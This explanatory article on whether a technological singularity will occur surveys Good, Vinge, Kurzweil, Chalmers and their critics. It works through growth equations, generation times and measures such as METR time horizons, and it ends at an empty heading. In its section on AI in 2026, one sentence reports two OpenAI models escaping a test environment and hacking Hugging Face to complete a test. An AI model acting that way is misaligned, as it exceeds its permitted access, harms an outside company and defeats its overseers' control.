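# Whether a technological singularity will occur, and how it might fail, stay partial or be unwelcome

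## What a singularity would be and how it could fail, stay partial or be unwelcome

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. The usual explanation is that once machines are good enough at building AI, they would build better machines, which would build better ones again. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann brought it into discussions of technology. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann saw accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later developed different versions of the idea, which people still debate.

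### A loop, a limit and a trend

The statistician Good (1965) contributed the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument depends on whether each gain in intelligence brings enough extra design ability to produce the next gain, not on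 the date or any trend in computing. Good assumed that each gain would be enough when he wrote "unquestionably". Chalmers later rebuilt Good's passage as a philosophical argument in *The Singularity*.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted the loop but drew a different conclusion from it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new ...". Vinge reasoned that people have always predicted a future made by minds like their own, and that the future would stop being made by such minds. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had met this problem first, when their most careful extrapolations began to end in something they could not describe. The singularity could arrive by any of four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological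 improvement of the brain. But it required minds beyond the human. Without them, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Vinge predicted that such minds would appear between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

Drawing on history, the inventor and author Kurzweil (2001) proposed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress itself doubles about every ten years. From this he derived his best-known figure, some 20,000 years of progress (at the rate of the year 2000) within the twenty-first century. Counting each decade at the speed reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. This sum is finite, and Kurzweil (2005) stated in *The Six Epochs* that growth rates would stay finite too, and would only look like a rupture to people who had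 not enhanced themselves. He expected most people to merge with the technology and keep up, by about 2045. The trend is hard to test because there is no agreed unit for "a year of progress".

Mild versions of all three views are compatible, but the strong versions conflict, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out. If technology follows smooth curves that let us date future inventions, then the future is predictable and Vinge is wrong. If smarter machines speed up research, the old curves stop applying when those machines arrive, and a forecast for 2099 that simply extends them is wrong too. Yudkowsky (2007) compared the strong form of Good's loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of only 0.9 others, a first improvement would yield about ten in total,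 including itself, before the process died out. Kurzweil's trend could then continue for decades without Good's explosion ever happening.

### Superhuman machines without a singularity

Human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) are levels of ability, while a singularity depends on how fast machines pass through such levels and whether people can follow. Vinge had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. That prediction may be right, but it needs its own argument, because reaching a level of ability doesn't guarantee rapid improvement beyond it. A computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and chess programs are now far better than any human player. This didn't lead to an intelligence explosion, because Good's loop requires ability at AI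 research, and playing chess well doesn't help anyone design a better chess computer.

Writers often use the terms for parts of this process interchangeably. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call the singularity the end state, an intelligence explosion the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement the mechanism that drives the process. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means that AI systems do some or all of the work of building their successors. It comes in degrees and can go on for years without accelerating progress. An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in AI ability, which happens because better AI builds better AI. A *mathematical* singularity, by contrast, is a point in time at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Nothing in the world will ever become infinite in this way, but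 a technological singularity could occur without that.

These distinctions now matter in practice, because prominent people say that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but that is recursive self-improvement, a weaker condition. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but his forecast of faster science, new industries and great wealth is much closer to Kurzweil. His evidence was that AI had started to work at the frontier of research, and he told the audience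 to expect the general speed-up in the coming years.

Both men help to run companies that sell AI, though that does not make them wrong. A singularity may also have no clear start. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describes a "soft takeoff" as a transition that takes years, and even its beginning and end are open to debate. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) described a similar takeoff, already under way, that so far felt "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

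### Whether it happens, how far it reaches and whether people want it

Much of the disagreement about the singularity comes from treating three questions as one: whether it will happen, meaning that machine research speeds itself up so much that people can't keep up; how far it would reach if it did; and whether people would want the result.

A speed-up could be partial in several ways. It might cover only tasks whose results a computer can easily judge right or wrong. It might transform software but hardly touch the wider economy, because any step that is still slow or scarce, such as a clinical trial or a new power line, limits the whole process. Or it might stay within one company or country that doesn't share its best systems.

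The third question covers both outcomes that are bad for people and outcomes that people dislike even though they suffer no measurable harm. The owners of the machines may well answer it differently from everybody else.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. AI could come to outperform every human researcher while each further improvement takes several times as much research as the one before. The world would then have superhuman AI but no explosion, and machines would improve at a pace people can live with, as aircraft did. An explosion could also be confined to mathematics if a system sets itself problems, has a proof checker mark its answers and improves week after week by learning from the correct ones, while nothing comparable can mark its attempts to run a school. Or AI could improve itself in every field, follow instructions and help eliminate most diseases,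 but a generation later most people could have no work that anyone needs and no say in what happens, and wish that it had gone otherwise.

Early writers left open whether the outcome would be good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. His better-known 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge wrote in 1993 that things could get "pretty bad", and that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. Even the best case troubled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he doubted that it would still feel any kinship with the person it had once been.

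### Vinge on a future without one

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk given fourteen years after the essay, Vinge (2007) asked what the future would look like without a singularity, though he still considered one the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. In his scenario, hardware keeps improving, but nobody works out how to write software that makes use of it. Ever larger projects fail, some so completely that their owners have to abandon them. Demand for faster chips then disappears, manufacturers reduce their efforts, and hardware stops improving even though it has reached no physical limit. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly enthusiasts in care homes in 2040, asking where the singularity was.

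Three long-run futures could follow from there. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation (MAD is mutually assured destruction), and a brief nuclear war ends civilisation. In "The Golden Age", the population settles at around three billion, education spreads, and people live long and peaceful lives. "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge found the most plausible, is a cycle of disasters and recoveries in which the heroes are archaeologists and people who salvage old software. As a remedy, he proposed self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, starting with at least a tenfold cut in the cost of reaching orbit.

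The premise that software would never work has aged badly, since software is now the field in which AI has advanced most visibly. In 1993 Vinge had described another way a singularity could fail, in which engineers cannot automate the growing complexity of design work and performance curves level off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway. That version is closer to today's doubts, which concern rising difficulty and scarce inputs. Vinge's other point in the talk, that a future without a singularity is not safe by default, has lasted better than its premise. Such a future would still include war and environmental damage, and a successful singularity might have dealt with some of these problems.

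### How developers build AI models, and two ways to measure them

Whether the loop can run today depends on how people make AI. A current model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers (the weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers start with roughly random weights and have the network predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more likely. Later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. Training a leading model takes weeks or months. Developers then run it on new inputs without changing the weights. An *agent* is a model run repeatedly with tools, so that it can search, write code, look at the result and try again. The finished weights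 are a file, so a developer with one good artificial researcher can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

Those chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. These uses compete, so serving more customers leaves less compute for testing new training methods. Progress can come from more compute or from better software, which gets more ability out of the same compute. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper by the research organisation Forethought, uses this distinction to separate three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought expects automation to reach the software loop first. That loop is also the quickest, because each cycle requires a new model, whereas each cycle of the production loop requires new factories. If the software loop can accelerate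 progress without more chips, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, test a model on them, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that the METR researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This means the model had an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person most of a working day.

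People regularly misread this number. METR (2026) had to clarify that the hours are how long the tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work unattended. The model may need far fewer hours. The tasks are also largely software work, so the number is little guide to performance in jobs that look different. Measuring it requires tasks that the best models still fail, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even an expanded set had nearly run out of them by then.

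The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around the last problem by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The method comes from school examinations, where it is used to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so that a good result on a hard test counts for more. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score of 150 is not "15% better" than 130. Only the differences between scores and changes in their slope over time are meaningful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting sudden accelerations as one of its uses.

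When the index was released, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the index and an exponential curve on METR's chart, so whether a curve looks like an explosion depends on what its axis measures.

At the end of 2026, AI systems write software better than the vast majority of professional engineers, and Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, drugs designed largely by AI are in trials, and AI can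 operate laboratory equipment remotely. Developers don't fully control these systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete the test. AI also helps build its successors.

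## The mathematics of accelerating self-improvement

A feedback loop can speed up, hold a steady pace or die away, depending on how strongly each gain adds to the next. The standard equation for such a loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the time scale and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so a larger p means stronger feedback.

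The equation dA/dt = kA^p can be solved by dividing both sides by A^p and adding up the time that each small gain in A takes. With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, p = 1/2 gives 2√A − 2 = t, or A = (1 + t/2)². With p = 1, the result is ln A = t, or A = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p = 2, it is 1 − 1/A = t, or A = 1/(1 − t). Only this last solution reaches infinity in a finite time, at t = 1.

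| Time until A reaches | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| infinity | never | never | 1 |

With p = 2, each tenfold gain takes a tenth as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the point at which feedback between human knowledge and computer speed produces a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. This produced a singularity, but he thought the assumption "surely too optimistic" because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. When he made speed proportional to knowledge, growth was only exponential. When he made it proportional to the square of knowledge, the singularity returned, but he could not work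 out what happened for exponents between 1 and 2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity, which comes later as p approaches 1. With the same starting values, knowledge becomes infinite at t = 10 for p = 1.1 and at t = 100 for p = 1.01.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists can derive p from the way research behaves. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a growth equation in which L researchers raise the level of technology A at the rate

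dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because many of them work on the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers could raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A. As an example from AI, Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that developers have already removed the duplicated text from the web pages they train on, and they can't make that gain again.

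A constant number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth in this equation. AI changes the result because better software enlarges the research workforce. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work it gets out of each unit of compute. Then C units of compute supply AI labour L = CA. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

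If compute is fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The growth exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when λ/β > 1.

That ratio, called the research returns or r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why, suppose that research effort L and software A both grow at steady exponential rates. The growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β, which is constant only if A^β grows as fast as L^λ, so each doubling of effort must bring λ/β doublings of software. If r is 2, one doubling of effort quadruples the AI workforce on the same chips, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only about 40%, and the loop slows down. Tadepalli's range for r includes values above and below 1.

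Researchers usually estimate r rather than p because, as Tadepalli notes, the level of technology has no natural units. If one analyst's A is the square of another's, they will find different values of β and p for the same history. But they will still agree on how many times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of research effort, which equals r when A measures efficiency, as it does here.

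The step L = CA rests on the strong assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that if only the total quantity of research labour matters, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, efficiency gains alone eventually stall because the tasks that only humans can do delay everything else.

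In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same step. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The disagreement is mostly about the starting point. Ord discusses a model in which AI can already do research as well as people, while Tadepalli starts with AI that can do only part of it. Before full automation, Tadepalli's objection seems stronger, and r above 1 in efficiency is then not enough for an explosion.

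### Why steps matter

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord's main correction is that real loops run in steps, because a better AI system can't contribute to research until it is finished. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. At a distance of 30 metres, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back. Steps that short hardly matter, but an AI developer's may last months or years.

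Suppose the strongest of the three loops in the table, p = 2, runs in steps of one time unit, and A grows by A² at each step. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It has only reached 2 at t = 1, when the smooth curve becomes infinite. The stepped version soon overtakes every exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because there are finitely many steps before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

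For A to become infinite by some date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before then. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the successive generation times, a mathematical singularity occurs if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum, and
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

Neither condition can make up for the other. Suppose the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero too slowly for their sum to be finite (about 12,000 generations fit into ten times the length of the first), so there is no singularity even if every step multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation instead takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite, at about 101 times the length of the first generation, and A becomes infinite by then even if the nth step adds only 1/n to it. A curve can steepen because each step rises higher or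 because each step takes less time, but only shorter steps can make it vertical.

In a smooth model, growth can also be faster than exponential without producing a singularity. Economists' usual equation excludes this case because it makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of A, A^p, and every p above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt is some other function f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is then the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level A₀ to infinity, and a singularity requires that integral to be finite. With f(A) = A log A it is infinite, even though A log A grows faster than A. The solution is the double exponential A₀^(e^t).

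This loop would never move if A started at exactly 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Moravec avoided the problem by using A(1 + log A) as the growth rate, which gives A = exp(e^t − 1). A is then about 5.6 at t = 1, 595 at t = 2 and 194 million at t = 3, and it remains finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets makes A reach infinity at t = 1.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise in practice if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A. He arrived at this form independently of Kurzweil, who had favoured it in 2003, partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. In smooth models it lies in a very narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity, and a little extra duplication or difficulty would push a real process out of that range. But if each step of the self-improvement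 loop takes some minimum time, any gain that grows faster than in proportion to A produces this kind of growth. Ord therefore considers it the default form of explosive growth.

### Solomonoff's loop, with and without a shortest step

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) describes the best-known self-improvement loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. It starts from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. If progress is proportional to the number of computer scientists, adding an artificial research community as large as the human one would cut the halving time to two years. As computing became cheaper, the same money would buy a still larger artificial community.

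Ord reduces this to a series. Once AI does the work of improving computers, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years in total, and both of Ord's conditions hold.

Yudkowsky used the same series in 1996 to argue that computing power would become infinite four years after AI researchers reached human level. The economist Robin Hanson objected at once. His first point was that "Computer power does not equal smartness" (Hanson 1996). Chalmers calls the series a speed explosion, which could happen without any gain in intelligence, and then combines speed with intelligence. If each new machine is twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent, both quantities pass every finite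 level within four years. Ord's theorem implies that the 10% has no effect on that date. A gain of 1% would give the same result, because the four years come entirely from each step taking half as long as the last.

Solomonoff's own equations gave a less dramatic result because they included spending on AI. If one year's spending, at initial prices, was enough to match the whole human computer science community, the equations reached infinity after about 4½ years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21½. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity either, writing that in science such a result usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point. But he thought that, with the one-tenth spending, a hundredfold larger research community within 11 years was very likely.

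Now suppose that no step can take less than 1.5 months, perhaps because a new chip or model takes at least that long to make. Each step still doubles speed. The first five steps take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 1.5 months, as before, and end after 3.875 years. Every later step takes 1.5 months.

| Years since the start | Speed with no shortest step | Speed with a shortest step of 1.5 months |
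|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 |
| 5 | – | 16,384 |
| 6 | – | about 4.2 million |

The limited and unlimited histories are identical until a few weeks before the supposed singularity. Then the limited one grows exponentially, doubling eight times a year, which is a 256-fold annual gain. Growth at the original pace of one doubling every two years would have given a factor of 8 after six years.

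Researchers disagree about how short the shortest step could be. Training a leading model takes months, but better software can cut that time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that when researchers find a method that halves the compute needed for training, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time, if it can spread the work over enough chips at once. Forethought's central guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Using one more doubling to shorten training raises this to six, so progress still accelerates, but slightly more slowly.

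Starting with long training runs causes a longer delay. In a simple simulation by Forethought, AI software took about 5 months to reach infinity without retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100 days. Neither of Forethought's calculations sets a minimum step length, and Forethought expects AI to hit some other limit before infinity. Its reply therefore shows that retraining need not prevent acceleration, but does not refute Ord's objection to a true singularity.

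Ord grants that some loops are very fast. An agent can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. But that improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Designing a new generation of chip-making machines, by contrast, can take decades. He thinks each loop probably has a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can remove.

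If so, an explosion would pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. Automation then shortens the generation time, and growth is faster than exponential for as long as the shortening continues. When the steps can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, at machine speed. It finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. This sequence assumes that each step multiplies A by the same factor. If each step only added a fixed amount, growth in the machine-speed phase would be linear.

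### What the equations can say about real AI

An equation that goes to infinity can still be useful. Exponential growth describes bacteria well until their food runs out, and a curve with a singularity could likewise describe AI well over a large range of ability before it fails. If the limit on AI ability is many orders of magnitude above today's level, the curve might be accurate for only a short time and still cover most of the change.

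It is harder to know which curve we are on. If A starts at 1 and k = 1, then at t = 1 the levels for p = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9, differences smaller than the noise in any existing measure of AI. At t = 9 they are about 600, 8,100 and 10 billion. Accelerating growth doesn't show that a singularity is coming either. Ord points out that if some measure of AI grows at a rate of 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, it follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is always finite. An economist using the power equation would still infer from this pattern that p is above 1 and that a singularity is coming.

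More data would reduce the noise, but researchers can only observe the levels of A that AI has already reached, and whether a singularity occurs depends on how the loop behaves at every future level. A measured r above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and a measured r below 1 can't rule one out. Any forecast that goes further assumes that the loop will keep the same mathematical form.

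The choice of what A measures also matters, since the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with the Epoch index and the time horizon. Switching between such scales doesn't remove a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

Whether a quantity becomes infinite can depend on how it is measured. If a system's error rate on some kind of task falls to zero on a certain day, its average time between failures becomes infinite that day, but its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon works in a similar way. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality. Similarly, unlimited effective compute would solve a great many problems, but it might do little for work whose quality no algorithm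 can judge. This is a reason to be wary of the software loop derived above, in which A measures only efficiency.

Progress could still be fast without a mathematical singularity. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year, and people would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond. That could be a technological singularity in the ordinary sense, even with p no higher than before. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation time, because it strongly affects what happens next and developers already know how long their own training runs take.

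## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

An equation such as dA/dt = kA^p describes how a feedback loop behaves, but it gives no reason to expect AI to have a strong one. Good only asserted that it would. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which premise they reject.

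### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

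Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and he qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war.

Chalmers has two main reasons for expecting AI. First, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Second, the brain appears to be a machine, which people could in principle simulate. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

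The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Likewise, simulating a brain more exactly wouldn't make the simulation more intelligent than the brain. Developers can extend machine learning, however, by improving the algorithm or training for longer, and Chalmers thinks any route to AI would soon lead to a method that can be extended like this.

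The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. The loop continues only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If it holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

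Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. In the example, an obstacle that appears after the 49th generation would prevent infinite intelligence but not a hundredfold jump. To rule out the jump as well, critics have to show that the obstacle comes early.

Chalmers also does not need to assume that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument could use programming ability instead, if better programmers can build systems that program better still. But an explosion in programming would matter to most people only if it also improved other abilities, such as doing science or making peace. Chalmers calls it a correlation obstacle when those other abilities fail to improve. He replies that a system that is poor at something might still be good at building other systems that do it well. That is plausible for science, but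 he accepts that the strength of the links between abilities is an open question. If they are weak, there could be a real explosion confined to a few fields.

Chalmers calls the other two groups of obstacles structural and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles would make the loop itself fail, either because intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, because people can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, or because the gains shrink. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which would leave the ability unused because of disasters, shortages of energy or money, unwillingness to continue, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. Most of his critics have focused on structural obstacles.

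### Fast dogs and slow learners

The computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts the first two premises. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave six arguments against runaway growth afterwards.

His first, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, takes the difference between speed and intelligence further. He imagines a simulated society running on ever faster computers. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the activity accelerate until they can't tell it from noise. A speed explosion has happened, but nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Adding more inhabitants doesn't make any of them cleverer either.

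This objection doesn't refute Chalmers, who also treats speed and intelligence as independent, and it has less force when the fast thinker is a researcher instead of a dog. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds of our time, and as much as would fit between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. Their experiments would still take time, but they would hardly need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. People might be unable to follow such a world even if no mind in it were more intelligent than a human one.

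Hutter and Yudkowsky disagree more sharply about software. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" in a simulated society with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improve. Yudkowsky expects better-designed minds to matter more than larger, faster or more numerous ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of a human. If Hutter is right, a software intelligence explosion is implausible, because by definition it happens without more chips.

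Walsh's second argument is that human intelligence is no special threshold. He says that writers who treat it as a tipping point rarely specify whether they mean the average person or the cleverest one, and that they assume their conclusion if they assume people are clever enough to start the process. Defenders can accept most of this. Chalmers allows that the loop could begin with a system well below human level overall, if it could build better ones, and Yudkowsky thinks the loop requires far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine. The real threshold is the ability to do AI research without much human help. Walsh is right that people might be unable to build a system that reaches it. His doubt is harder to share now that AI does part of this research, but doing part of it isn't enough to sustain the loop.

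The third argument, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that the ability to do a task is different from the ability to get better at it. When deep learning improved speech recognition, the speech recognisers did nothing to improve deep learning. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

This was a fair description of AI in 2016, when people made every improvement to the algorithms. Today AI systems write much of the code for their successors, which no speech recogniser could do. Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve itself. But an AI that writes excellent code may still be unable to invent a better way of learning. If AI remains unable to do this, Walsh's argument rules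 out a large jump in intelligence by this route, as well as infinite growth.

### A ceiling on intelligence

Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits. The laws of physics constrain every machine, and complex systems can have their own limits. Dunbar's number, an observed relation between brain size and group size in primates, suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to its limit, or that the limit is far above us.

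Hutter makes the idea of a ceiling on intelligence precise by using a measure that scores any agent between 0 and 1. The score reflects how well the agent can be expected to achieve goals, averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest score, so real machines can approach the maximum but never reach it.

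A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can compute it, so players can keep improving without reaching it. Suppose a chess program's score, I, rises steadily towards 1, which represents perfect play. On Hutter's alternative scale, 1/(1 − I), a score of 0.99 becomes 100 and a score of 1 becomes infinity, although the games are the same. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but he notes that a tiny lead can still decide who wins, as in a sprint.

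A ceiling on intelligence rules out infinite intelligence, but it prevents a large jump only if people are already near it, which Hutter doubts but can't exclude. Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had stopped right at the limit. Yudkowsky points to the brain's hardware: neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and the brain gives off roughly a million times the minimum heat that physics requires for its operations. These figures show how much faster a mind could be, but they don't show how much wiser it could be. Chess is better evidence about that, because people studied the game for centuries and machines still surpassed the best players by a wide margin.

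Walsh's argument from computational complexity concerns problems that rapidly get harder as they grow. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only about 20 units larger in the same time. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no computer, however fast, can solve every case. Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice, though these also have limits.

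Yudkowsky dismisses the claim that an explosion is impossible because a computer can't turn itself into something more powerful than any computer. Human brains almost certainly have the same limit, yet people became far more capable than chimpanzees. Computational complexity rules out a machine that can solve every problem, but it would prevent a large jump in capability only if improving AI were itself an intractable problem with no good shortcuts. Walsh gives no reason to think it is.

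### Do the gains shrink?

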